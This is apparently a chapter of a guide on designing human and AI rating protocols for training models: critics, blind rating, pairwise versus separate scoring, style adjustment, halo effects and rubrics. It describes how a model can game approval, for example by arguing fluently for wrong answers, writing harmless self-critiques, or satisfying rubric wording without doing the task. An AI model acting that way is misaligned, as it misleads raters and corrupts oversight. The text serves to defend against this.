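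A critic rewarded for getting raters to agree with it becomes a second source of persuasion. It is better for the developer to plant flaws in the training outputs and reward the critic for finding them. Some of the outputs should have no flaws, and the critic should be penalized for inventing any. If one model writes both the answer and the critique, its reward for the critique must not depend on approval of the answer, or it will learn to write harmless criticisms of its own mistakes.

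### When to show critiques, and which answers to attack

None of these experiments compared showing critiques before a first verdict with showing them after it. Saunders and colleagues showed them from the start, while Rahman and Carro recorded a verdict before the arguments began. As with justifications, asking for a first verdict makes this a staged rating. The developer can then use items with gold labels to count how many verdicts changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, and can choose which verdict to train on.

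Raters who give a verdict before seeing critiques may defend it, like the radiologists who rarely revised a provisional diagnosis. Asking for a full verdict first could also add a lot of time to a 50-minute code review. In that case, the developer might collect first verdicts only on a sample of items with gold labels and show critiques from the start on the rest.

Critics should scrutinize right answers as closely as wrong ones. If critiques appear mainly on answers that the developer already suspects, raters will learn to treat any critique as a sign that the answer is wrong, and will stop checking whether the critique is correct. Testing a critic only on wrong answers is worse, because a critic that objects to everything would get a perfect score.

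Suppose raters without critiques accept 70 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. A critic points out a real flaw in half of the wrong answers, and raters confirm it in 80 per cent of those cases, so acceptance of wrong answers falls to 24 per cent. The critic also invents a flaw in 30 per cent of the right answers, and raters believe it half the time, so acceptance of right answers falls to 59.5 per cent. The gap between the two acceptance rates widens from 30 points to 35.5. But if nine in ten of the model's answers are right, then out of every 100 answers raters accept 1.6 fewer wrong ones and reject about 9.5 more right ones. The critiques help overall only if accepting a wrong answer is at least about six times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

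Equal scrutiny means running the same critic with the same instructions on every output, even if it finds more flaws in some than in others. Saunders and colleagues' model had to produce a critique even of a perfect answer, though a separate score could indicate whether the answer needed one. A rating protocol should allow the critic to report that it found nothing. Raters should still check those answers, because the critic may have missed a flaw or failed to describe it. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could sometimes detect a bad answer but not explain what was wrong with it.

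## Hide the source, then choose between comparing outputs and scoring them singly

The name of the model behind an answer can sway raters before they read it. Blind rating, which hides the model or person that produced an output, removes this influence with little effort. The developer then has to decide whether raters should choose between two outputs or score each one by itself, which affects how much attractive wording influences their ratings.

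### Running a blind rating

1. Software removes model and company names from the outputs, along with self-references such as "as an assistant trained by". It also drops questions that ask the model who it is.
2. It labels the outputs A and B at random, puts each model on the left equally often, and shuffles the order of the questions for every rater.
3. It shows all outputs in the same font and layout, and either displays headings and bold text in all of them or strips these from all of them.
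4. Raters judge the outputs.
5. Raters guess which model wrote each output and say what gave it away.

Written instructions can reinforce blinding. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) told evaluators that the labels A and B were arbitrary, and asked them not to identify the systems or let a guess affect their scores.

If two models each wrote half of the outputs, raters who can't tell which model wrote an output will guess correctly about half the time. With 400 guesses, the margin of error is about five points, so 60 per cent correct would show that something reveals the source. The blinding may have failed, or raters may have correctly assumed that the better answers came from the more famous model. Asking raters what gave the source away helps to distinguish these cases. They should guess only after they finish rating, since asking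 earlier would make them think about the source while they judge.

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) showed people one text by a person and one by an AI model, and asked them to guess which was which before choosing the one they preferred. About half of the guesses were wrong for rephrased paragraphs and persuasive texts, which fits the paper's conclusion that people could not tell the texts apart. For news summaries, however, 57 per cent of about 1,800 guesses were right, which is more than chance would explain. The AI summaries averaged 44 words and the human ones 36, so people may have used length as a clue.

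On public voting sites, some users try to make a model reveal its identity. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses a classifier to find these conversations and discards the votes from them. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the discarded votes were fewer than 4 per cent of all votes in July 2025.

Making formatting equal can make a right answer harder to recognise, for example by stripping out a table when a table is the best answer to the question. The developer can keep structure that the question calls for and remove only decoration, such as bold text and emoji.

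### How much a label changes a rating

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment in which 556 people compared passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small story in many styles, with versions by GPT-4. Each person saw five pairs and chose the passage that better matched a named style. One group saw no labels, another saw the true authors, and a third saw the labels swapped. Zhu and colleagues used the same three conditions for their texts, with 16,200 judgments in total.

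| How often people chose the AI's text | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary styles (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Rephrased paragraphs (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| News summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Persuasive texts (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |

The texts were the same in every column, so the labels alone moved choices by 14 points in one experiment and by 32 to 37 points in the other. AI judges would not have helped, since the labels moved choices by 34 points when Haverals and Martin gave the task to 13 models.

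Those labels distinguished people from AI, whereas a developer usually compares models with each other. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested model names. The researchers told 162 people they would be working with a particular GPT or Claude model, which was sometimes stronger or weaker than the one they really used. Before starting, people who had read an overly flattering description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who had read an unflattering one rated it at 4.79. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. The description made no difference to the quality of what people produced with the model. Participants rated a whole model, and a rater judging a single output might rely more or less on the model's name.

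Medical researchers have studied blinding for much longer, because doctors who know which patients received the new drug may see improvement that isn't there. Reviewers measure this bias with a ratio of odds ratios, which divides the treatment effect in unblinded assessments by the effect in blinded ones. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value below 1 means the unblinded assessments favour the treatment more than the blinded ones do.

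In *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016) pooled four studies covering outcomes of all kinds and found a ratio of 1.01. For yes-or-no outcomes that depend on the assessor's judgment, the ratio was 0.64. At that ratio, if blinded assessors found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20 per cent, unblinded assessors would report a cut of about 49 per cent.

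The contrast fits the idea that reputation matters most where there is room for opinion, but it may also reflect a difference in methods. The 0.64 came from a single study of trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome, while the pooled figure mostly compared different trials. A later review, *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023), combined three studies that made comparisons within trials and found a smaller bias, with a ratio of 0.86. Comparisons between trials gave 0.82, but the only one that adjusted for other design flaws gave 1.04, with a wide margin of error. Unblinded assessment probably inflates results, but by less than the 2016 figure for subjective outcomes suggests.

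A person judging whether an argument is sound needs to be blinded to its source, but a program that runs the model's code does not. None of the label experiments used answers that were clearly right or wrong, so they don't show how much blinding changes the false acceptance rate. If a famous name makes raters more likely to approve any answer, hiding it should lower false acceptance and raise false rejection.

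Hiding the source removes bias from reputation, but the text can still persuade raters. The fluent argument for 45 km/h reads the same whoever wrote it. Wen and colleagues' raters did not know which model they were judging, yet they accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained.

### Left and right

Raters may also favour an output because of where it appears, though this hardly happened in a large French data set. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a government website where people compare two anonymous models, and found that the model labelled A won 49.94 per cent of them.

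Position bias can appear when the setting changes. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two random models. In these votes it found a bias towards the model on the left and another towards models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates both biases and subtracts them from its scores.

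If the developer places outputs at random, a preference for the left side cancels out when many votes are averaged, but any single choice in the training data may still reflect where the output appeared. For important pairs, the developer can show the outputs to two raters in opposite positions and keep the choice only if both pick the same output, though this doubles the number of ratings needed for those pairs.

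### How choices become scores

Reward models use a formula called the Bradley-Terry model (1952) to turn choices into scores. Leaderboards use it too, with one score per AI model instead of one per output. *SciArena* (2025), a site that ranks AI models on questions about scientific papers, fits all the comparisons at once, so the order of the votes doesn't affect the scores.

Suppose model A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with model B, and B wins 70 per cent of its comparisons with model C. The odds are 60/40 = 1.5 that A beats B, and 70/30 = 2.33 that B beats C. The formula multiplies the odds along a chain, so A should beat C with odds of 3.5, or 78 per cent of the time, although the two have never met. Arena converts odds into points with

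difference in points = 400 × log₁₀(odds)

A is therefore 70 points above B, and B is 147 points above C. If the average is set at 1,000, A scores 1,096, B 1,026 and C 878. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

With real votes, raters would also compare A with C, and A might win more or less than 78 per cent of the time. The fitted scores are then a compromise between the results for the three pairs. They can't represent a cycle in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which might happen if raters judge one pair on accuracy and another on tone.

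The scores are also purely relative. Adding 100 points to every model's score changes no prediction, so no point on the scale marks where answers become correct. Comparing two individual outputs likewise doesn't show whether either is correct. If a rater compares our 45 km/h answer with a bare "50 km/h", the 45 km/h answer will probably win, and training will reward the better argued of two wrong answers.

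Pairs in which both outputs are wrong are common on hard questions. If a model answers a question correctly 10 per cent of the time and the developer pairs its outputs at random, both will be wrong in 81 per cent of pairs and exactly one will be right in 18 per cent. Most comparisons on that question can therefore only teach the model which wrong answer raters prefer.

### What speaks for each format

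With separate scoring, the rater sees one output at a time and accepts it, rejects it, or scores it, often from 1 to 7. A rater who knows the speed should be 40 km/h can reject both 45 and 50.

The figures for agreement between raters, which supporters of comparison often cite, are hard to interpret. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which two people made the same choice 63 per cent of the time when "tie" was an option, and 81 per cent of the time on pairs that neither had called a tie. Dropping ties leaves the easier pairs, so the higher figure overstates agreement. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators who compared conversations agreed on only 65 per cent of pairs even without ties, when 50 per cent would be expected by chance.

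These figures don't show how well the same people would have agreed if they had scored the outputs separately. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) comes closer to a direct comparison. Experts' separate scores for a set of texts correlated at 0.85 with Bradley-Terry scores from people's pairwise choices, so the two formats ranked the texts in much the same order.

Raters can also agree on a wrong answer, as the seven who chose 45 km/h did. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people's choices matched an AI judge's correctness scores in 41 of the 57 comparisons where they expressed a preference.

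The case for comparison is stronger when outputs differ only slightly. Two good summaries may both deserve 5 out of 7, but a rater who sees them together can say which is better. In *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (2025), an AI judge that scored texts separately gave most of them the same score, which made it nearly useless for choosing between them.

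Raters' standards also drift. A rater who has just read ten poor answers may give a mediocre one a 6, and some raters never use the top of the scale. Comparison avoids much of this because the rater applies the same standard to both outputs. A developer who prefers separate scores can repeat a few fixed outputs every week to detect drift, and can subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores. A yes-or-no verdict on correctness leaves less room for drift than a seven-point scale, though some raters will still be more lenient than others.

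Developers should let raters call a tie when comparing outputs. Annotators did so in 22 per cent of ratings in the dialogue study and in 39 of 96 in *Rational Clarification*. If the interface forces a choice on such pairs, raters may decide by length or tone, which are easy to see. Developers should either leave tied pairs out of reward-model training or count them as half a win for each side.

The formats also differ in workload. Scoring six outputs for one question takes six judgments, while comparing every pair takes 15, and each comparison requires reading two texts.

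### Do attractive features sway comparisons more?

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant but appealing features influence judges more in one format than in the other. The judges were four language models, not people.

The researchers first recorded which of two answers to a general question a judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier and more learned, or more flattering, without changing the facts or correcting any errors, as instructed. When the judges compared the answers again, they switched to the rewritten one about 35 per cent of the time. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the order reversed only 9 per cent of the time.

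Part of this difference may arise because separate scores are coarse and often tie, which leaves fewer chances for the order of two answers to reverse. In another test, with pairs of equally good answers, separate scores tied in 85 to 93 per cent of cases, whereas judges comparing the answers directly called a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent.

Another test suggests that coarseness isn't the whole explanation. Each question came with formatting instructions that software could check, such as "reply in exactly three paragraphs". One answer followed all of them, and the other broke one, two or three. At first, both comparisons and separate scores usually favored the better answer. After the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially when that answer broke only one or two instructions, but the accuracy of separate scores held steady.

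Research on AI evaluation does not seem to include the same test on human raters, though education research on marking essays by comparison may have something close. People might be less affected than these AI judges because they are more willing to call a tie. In the dialogue study, people called a tie on 22 per cent of pairs, while the two AI judges did so on 0.6 and 7.4 per cent. But the citation studies described earlier fit the AI judges' pattern. More citations went with more approval when answers were compared, but when answers were rated singly, citations beyond the first did not go with more approval.

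A developer could choose between the two methods by testing its own raters on pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Half the raters would compare the answers in each pair and half would score each answer singly, before and after a rewrite that makes the wrong answer more assertive.

### Adjusting for length and style

Public leaderboards rely on comparisons, so they try to remove the effect of style afterwards. They add a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

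P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + γ(z_A − z_B)))

Here r is a model's score, z measures a feature of its answer, such as length, and γ is the weight that voters appear to give that feature. The software estimates γ and all the scores together from the votes, then ranks the models by r alone.

Suppose model A beats model B 60 per cent of the time, which gives it a lead of 70 points. Its answers are longer by one standard deviation, the typical spread of length differences across the votes. Arena's published weight for length in 2024 was 0.249, or 43 points. Adjusting for length reduces A's lead to 27 points, so A would be expected to win 54 per cent of comparisons between answers of equal length.

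Since May 2025, Arena has by default shown the ranking adjusted for length, headings, lists and bold text, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which applies the same method to its own votes. Arena has also tried adjusting for emotional tone, which *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) calls sentiment control. In August 2025, Arena went back to the unadjusted formula for its leaderboard of models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently.

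Compar:IA also adjusts by default. In July 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues compared its live leaderboard with the adjustment off and on. Turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

It isn't clear that the adjusted ranking is better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their own adjusted rankings with seven sets of tests that don't depend on votes. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, though none of the changes was clearly different from zero. For the broadest measure, which covered 38 of the models, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703, and to 0.635 when they also adjusted for length, vocabulary and sentence structure. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium were not among the 38, so we can't tell from this comparison whether their large moves were justified.

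The adjustment may remove some of the credit for quality along with the bias, because good answers may also be longer and better organised. The features also overlap. Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation more bold text went with 27 per cent higher odds of winning when they considered bold text alone, 19 per cent when they included other formatting, and 11 per cent when they also included length and language.

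Only an experiment that changes the formatting but not the content can separate a bias toward formatting from a preference for quality. In a very small experiment of this kind in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs and preferred the formatted version 57 per cent of the time. The margin of error was about 13 points, so even the direction of the preference is uncertain.

Adjustment can also correct only for what software can measure. It would take as many points from the 45 km/h answer as from an equally long, sound explanation of 40 km/h, because it adjusts for length and can't detect the false step in the argument.

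Developers have a strong incentive to exploit whatever remains. In April 2025 the site's operators said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison, 2025). They added the public version to the site and tightened their rules.

### How many comparisons a small difference needs

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple estimate of the number of comparisons needed to detect that raters prefer one model to another:

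n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the distance between the win rate and one half. The constant is based on a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real preference and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 263 |
| 56% | about 731 |
| 55% | about 1,050 |
| 51% | about 26,300 |

These are best-case figures, because Lee leaves out ties and treats judgments as independent. If raters call a tie 22 per cent of the time, 731 decisive choices require about 937 pairs, or 78 hours at five minutes per pair. A test that stops at 200 pairs without a clear winner is therefore weak evidence that the models are equally good. Arena now shows this uncertainty by listing each model's rank with the range of ranks it could plausibly hold.

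Lee suggests that a fixed, well-chosen set of questions can reduce the number needed. The data only partly support this. For pairs of models tested on both MT-Bench, a fixed set, and Arena's open-ended questions, results varied about a third less from question to question on MT-Bench. But the typical margin of victory across all the pairs was no larger on MT-Bench (28.5 points from an even split, against 32.1 on Arena).

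### Choosing a format

When an answer can be wrong and raters have some way to tell, they should score each output on its own for correctness. Blind comparison with ties allowed is better when there is no right answer, as with two poems, or when the developer needs to detect a small difference in quality between similar outputs. If the developer wants to know why one output is better, raters can score several qualities separately.

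Many outputs have to be both correct and well written. For these, a pass mark for correctness can come before the comparison:

1. Raters judge each output alone and pass or fail it on correctness.
2. If one output passes and the other fails, the developer records the one that passed as better, however well the other reads.
3. If both pass and give the same answer, raters compare them for clarity and usefulness, with a tie allowed.
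4. If both pass but give different answers to a question with only one right answer, at least one rater was wrong, and the pair goes to a slower check.
5. If both fail, the developer records no winner.

Then neither answer can win if both are wrong. An answer of 40 km/h with a sound explanation still beats a bare "40 km/h" at step 3, so the protocol rewards the model for explaining its answer well.

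The pass mark is only as reliable as the raters' verdicts. Suppose raters accept 70 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, and judge a pair with one of each. If the two verdicts are independent, only the right answer passes in 42 per cent of cases and only the wrong one in 12 per cent. Both pass in 28 per cent and go to the slower check, and both fail in 18 per cent. The right answer therefore wins in 78 per cent of the pairs that produce a winner at once. Hiding justifications and supplying evidence belong at step 1, where they can raise that share.

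The combined format requires two verdicts per pair, plus a comparison or a slower check when both outputs pass. The developer can reuse each output's verdict in every pair that includes that output, so four outputs to a question need four verdicts and at most six comparisons. If all four fail, the developer should still train on the failing verdicts as low scores, or the model will learn nothing from the questions that are hardest for it.

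## Score each criterion separately

A pass mark for correctness works only if raters can judge correctness apart from an output's other qualities, which is hard to do. Someone who enjoys a clear explanation is likely to score it higher for accuracy too, even on a form that gives each quality its own line.

### The halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, writing that raters coloured their scores for particular traits with "a halo belonging to the individual as a whole". In ratings of AI outputs, the halo effect occurs when a rater's impression of one quality affects their scores for the others.

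Two scores can also rise and fall together because the qualities they measure are related. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, call this "true halo" and call the part that comes from raters' biases "illusory halo". A model that is good at mathematics will probably be more accurate and also explain itself better, so a developer should expect some correlation between accuracy and clarity.

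It is difficult to tell from scores alone whether two qualities are really linked or whether raters let a general impression affect both scores. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) reports ratings of 776 conversations with seven AI models, in which scores for response quality and task completion correlated at 0.793. The paper treats this as a real link, since a model that responds well also tends to get the task done. That is plausible, but people who marked everything up because they enjoyed a conversation would produce the same figure. In an older experiment, *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes in which the real correlation between qualities varied widely. The correlations in their ratings differed reliably only when the real ones differed extremely.

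### A confident tone can pass for accuracy

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether raters could judge different kinds of error separately. Crowdworkers read news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models, and answered yes or no to questions about ten types of error. They saw outputs in pairs, and in some pairs one output responded to a completely different request.

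Raters had instructions to judge each type of error separately and to pass a correct but irrelevant response on factual accuracy. They still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the misplaced responses. The halo effect did not extend to every criterion, since they reported no more repetition or bad formatting than usual.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write in different tones. The researchers checked 300 outputs themselves and compared the error rates they found with the crowdworkers' rates:

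| Tone | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers | Faulty outputs that crowdworkers passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The last column is the nearest equivalent to a false acceptance rate. It follows from the other two columns if both rates hold for the same outputs and every error the crowdworkers reported was real. If some of those reports were mistaken, the crowdworkers missed even more errors.

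The 300 outputs covered five writing styles, with at most 60 outputs in each, too few for the researchers' own error rates to show that assertive outputs really contained more errors. The researchers also knew what they hoped to find. But the crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive outputs and the most in the cautious ones, where the researchers found the fewest. A cautious tone may therefore also lead raters to reject correct answers, though the published figures don't include a false rejection rate.

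Tone probably mattered so much because raters did little fact-checking. Hosking and colleagues told them to look facts up but paid £0.60 per pair of outputs. Median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes reading both outputs and checking each for at least seven types of error, which left little time to look anything up.

This experiment used models from 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated it with current ones. The closest recent evidence is *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), in which people scored AI answers on a list of criteria over several rounds. They merged the criteria into a few broad judgments and, for instance, confused how up to date an answer was with how deep it was. They also relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references.

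### Four layouts for the same criteria

Suppose that a rater has two outputs to the question about the car. One argues fluently for 45 km/h, and the other gives 40 km/h in a clumsy, hesitant way. The criteria are accuracy, clarity and tone, each scored from 1 to 7. If the rater could judge every quality in isolation, the fluent output would get 2, 7 and 6, and the clumsy one 6, 3 and 3. The rater's general impression is the average of the three, which is 5 for the fluent output and 4 for the clumsy one. Halo then pulls each score towards that impression:

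score = s + h × (g − s)

Here s is the score the rater would give in isolation, g is the general impression, and h is the strength of the halo, from 0 to 1. The table applies this to four ways of organising the work. The halo strengths and times are invented. The times allow two minutes to read an output and half a minute to give a score.

| Layout | Halo (h) | Accuracy score, fluent 45 km/h | Accuracy score, clumsy 40 km/h | Time for 100 outputs |
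|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | not applicable | none (5 overall) | none (4 overall) | 4.2 hours |
| One rater scores all criteria for an output, then moves on | 0.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 5.8 hours |
| One rater scores accuracy for every output, then clarity, then tone | 0.25 | 2.75 | 5.5 | up to 12.5 hours |
| A different rater for each criterion | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12.5 hours |

Reducing halo widens the gap between the accuracy scores, but a developer who adds up the criteria with equal weights loses this benefit. In this model, halo moves points from one criterion to another without changing their average. The fluent output averages 5 and the clumsy one 4 in every layout, so the wrong answer always gets the higher total.

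Scoring each criterion separately helps only if accuracy has its own pass mark or a heavy weight in the total. If the other two criteria split the remaining weight equally, the right answer wins when accuracy carries more than 47 per cent of the total weight, assuming no halo effect. With a halo of 0.5, accuracy needs more than 60 per cent.

Universities use the third layout to assess applicants, and call it horizontal scoring. In Stier, Cameron and colleagues (2022), *The development and psychometric properties of a measure*, raters who scored one part of every application before going on to the next part needed about 12 minutes per application, the same as in an earlier phase of the project with other applications. Horizontal scoring probably adds more time for AI outputs, because a rater who scores an output for accuracy and later for clarity has to read the same text twice, whereas an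 application consists of separate documents, such as a CV and a reference letter. Stier and colleagues cite research finding that horizontal scoring reduces halo, but did not test this.

### What essay marking shows about these layouts

The best comparison comes from a test company's study, *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring* (Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2012), in which six groups of 40 trained raters scored the same 2,000 school essays. Four groups each scored a single quality (development of ideas, organisation, voice, or conventions such as spelling). The fifth group scored all four, and the sixth gave one overall score. Two raters from each group scored every essay, and the researchers added the two raters' scores together.

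The correlations between qualities ranged from 0.42 to 0.63 when a different group scored each quality, and from 0.55 to 0.75 when the same raters scored all four. All the raters scored the same essays, so the difference must have come from the raters, though the researchers had not assigned people to groups at random.

A large part of the correlation was real, however. Random errors by raters make two qualities look less related than they are, and a standard correction estimates the real correlation:

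real correlation ≈ observed correlation / √(R₁ × R₂)

R is the reliability of each summed score, which equals 2r / (1 + r) if single raters correlate at r. For organisation and voice, the separate groups had an observed correlation of 0.63 and reliabilities of about 0.67 and 0.64, which gives a real correlation of about 0.96. Raters could hardly tell the two qualities apart. For the group that scored everything, the observed correlation was 0.75, and the same calculation gives 1.24. A real correlation can't exceed 1, so part of the 0.75 must come from raters who carried the same error from one quality into the other.

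Using separate raters does not remove halo completely. In a statistical model fitted by Lai and colleagues, even scores from groups that each rated a single quality shared some variation that the four qualities did not explain, which the researchers found puzzling. One possible reason is that everyone read the whole essay, so whatever impressed the raters of organisation also impressed the raters of voice. This matters for approval gaming because a rater who scores only accuracy still reads a response's assertive tone. Assigning a different rater to each criterion prevents one person's enthusiasm from spreading across criteria, but it can't correct an impression that all the raters share.

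Changing the order of the criteria is easier, but the benefit seems small. In one experiment, 11 newly trained raters scored 30 English learners' essays on content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. The software showed one criterion at a time and did not let them go back. Across the group, the halo effect was about as strong in reverse order as in the usual order, and slightly weaker in random order. The results for individual raters were less clear. Three gave suspiciously uniform scores in the random order, compared with four in the usual order and two in reverse. Developers may as well shuffle the criteria, since it takes almost no effort.

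To keep halo in the reference scores as low as possible, four experienced teachers in the same experiment scored one criterion per session, with at least a week between sessions and the essays in a new order each time. That would be too slow for routine rating, but a developer could use it for a small set of gold labels.

### Why halo figures are hard to compare

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) gives developers a good reason to distrust any single number computed from ordinary ratings to monitor halo. The audit used a common measure, which fits a statistical model to predict every score from the essay's quality and the rater's strictness, then checks whether the prediction errors for different criteria still correlate.

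Trained human raters had halo values between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model included only their own scores. When Sunkavalli added AI judges' scores and refitted the model, the same raters' values rose to between 0.36 and 0.59. This is probably because a model fitted to a few people's scores counts their shared impression as essay quality, but counts it as error once AI judges supply most of the scores.

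The choice also reversed one of the audit's conclusions. The planned analysis suggested that AI judges showed at least as much halo as people, but when all the raters were included in the same statistical model, no AI judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. A developer should therefore measure halo with an experiment like the one Lai and colleagues ran, in which one group scores outputs on every criterion and other groups each score the same outputs on just one.

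Separate scoring is easy to arrange with AI judges because each criterion can have its own request. In a test of six inexpensive judges, this reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16. The effect on accuracy is less certain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three AI judges on single criteria and on whole rubrics, and reached the same main conclusions about them either way.

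### Criteria that are hard to talk past

A rubric is a written list of criteria, each judged separately. Many recent rubrics use much narrower criteria than "accuracy" or "clarity". *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls a rubric atomic if every criterion is a yes-or-no question, and includes HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of health advice, in this group. For HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 different criteria, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion carries points, negative for undesirable behaviour, and an AI judge decides which criteria a response meets. Developers have since written rubrics for fields such as law and finance, and now use rubrics to train models as well as to test them.

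A yes-or-no question leaves less room for a general impression than a seven-point scale, but the format alone is not enough. The crowdworkers in the experiment on tone were answering yes-or-no questions too. "Is the response factually incorrect?" still asks for a broad judgment, and a rater who doesn't know the facts will fall back on how the response sounds. A better criterion names something that the rater can look for:

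| Easy to talk past | Harder to talk past |
|---|---|
| Is the answer accurate? | Does the response give 40 km/h as the average speed? |
| Is the reasoning sound? | Does the response divide the total distance by the total time? |
| Does the response describe the drug's benefits fairly? | Does the response say that the pain relief had gone by the third month? |

Criteria like those on the right require expertise from the person who writes the rubric rather than from the rater. A rater who can't do the sum can still see that an answer of 45 doesn't match the 40 in the rubric. But a mistake in the rubric affects every output, and a narrow criterion can reject good work. One correct solution to the car problem uses the formula 2ab / (a + b), which never mentions total distance or total time, so it would fail the criterion about reasoning. A yes-or-no format also doesn't guarantee agreement. On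 a sample of HealthBench responses, the AI judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested matched the human verdicts on only 70 to 80 per cent of criteria.

Small criteria also make an error among correct statements harder to miss. Researchers usually call a summary faithful only if the source supports every sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people who give one verdict on a whole summary approve it when most sentences are right. They had five AI models score each sentence in four collections of summaries that already had human verdicts. In two collections, the human verdicts followed the average sentence score more closely than the worst one, whichever model did the scoring. In the other two, this held for three of the five models.

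AI models make mistakes too, and a single false alarm changes the worst score far more than the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore also looked at summaries that people had approved but all five models had objected to, whether or not the models flagged the same sentence. These made up 2 to 40 per cent of approved summaries, depending on the collection. In a sample of them, an annotator checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged and confirmed that 61 were wrong. A developer who needs every claim to be right should ask about each claim and apply the "every sentence" rule in software.

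The developer should also settle the criteria before anyone sees the outputs to be rated. Someone who has just read the fluent case for 45 km/h might well add "explains the reasoning step by step" to the list, which would give points to the output that inspired it. But people rarely foresee every way an output can go wrong, so the developer can study outputs from a pilot to find the common failures, revise the rubric, and then apply the final version to new outputs.

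### What a rubric costs

Scoring each criterion separately takes raters longer. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for checking a pair of outputs for errors, compared with £0.30 for scoring a pair overall, and the error check was still only superficial.

Writing rubrics takes more time than scoring with them when each question needs its own. If an expert spends 30 minutes on a rubric and raters use it to judge two outputs, it adds 15 minutes of expert time per output. That falls to nine seconds if the developer reuses the question for 200 outputs during training. Question-specific rubrics therefore suit a fixed set of questions better than a stream of new ones from users. A model can draft the criteria, but an expert still has to check them, because a model that wrongly calculates an answer of 45 km/h will put that answer in the rubric.

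A list also omits things, so a response could meet all ten criteria and still recommend something dangerous that nobody had thought of. The rating form can end with a question such as "Is anything else seriously wrong?", and any output that gets a "yes" can go to a slower check. Omissions do more damage in training, where a model can learn to satisfy the wording of a rubric without doing what its author wanted.

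Finally, somebody has to choose the weights, and that choice can decide the result. In the earlier example, if a rubric gives five points for the right speed and one point for each of eight aspects of presentation, a polished wrong answer scores 8 and a bare right answer scores 5. A pass mark for the essential criteria prevents this, because minor points can then no longer make up for a wrong answer.

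### The case for an overall score

One overall score is faster, needs no rubric, and lets raters consider qualities that nobody listed. It also doesn't require raters to score qualities separately when they can't tell them apart. Lai and colleagues concluded that their four essay scores measured at most two distinguishable qualities, conventions and everything else. Halo also does little harm if the developer only wants to rank outputs by general quality, and it can make the ranking more consistent.

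The evidence on agreement between raters doesn't clearly favour either format. According to Lai and colleagues, some earlier studies found overall scores more reliable and others found the opposite. In their own experiment, two raters gave the same overall score 52 per cent of the time, and the same score for a single quality 54 to 61 per cent of the time.

The main objection to overall scores is that they give factual errors too little weight. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, a separate group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. A model trained on such scores would gain more from always answering than from answering correctly.

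None of the studies of these layouts measured how often raters accepted convincing wrong answers under each one, so the choice has to rest on indirect evidence. When correctness matters, that evidence supports a short form with a few checkable yes-or-no questions about correctness, which the output must pass, and one overall score for everything else. If the budget allows, different raters should complete the two parts.

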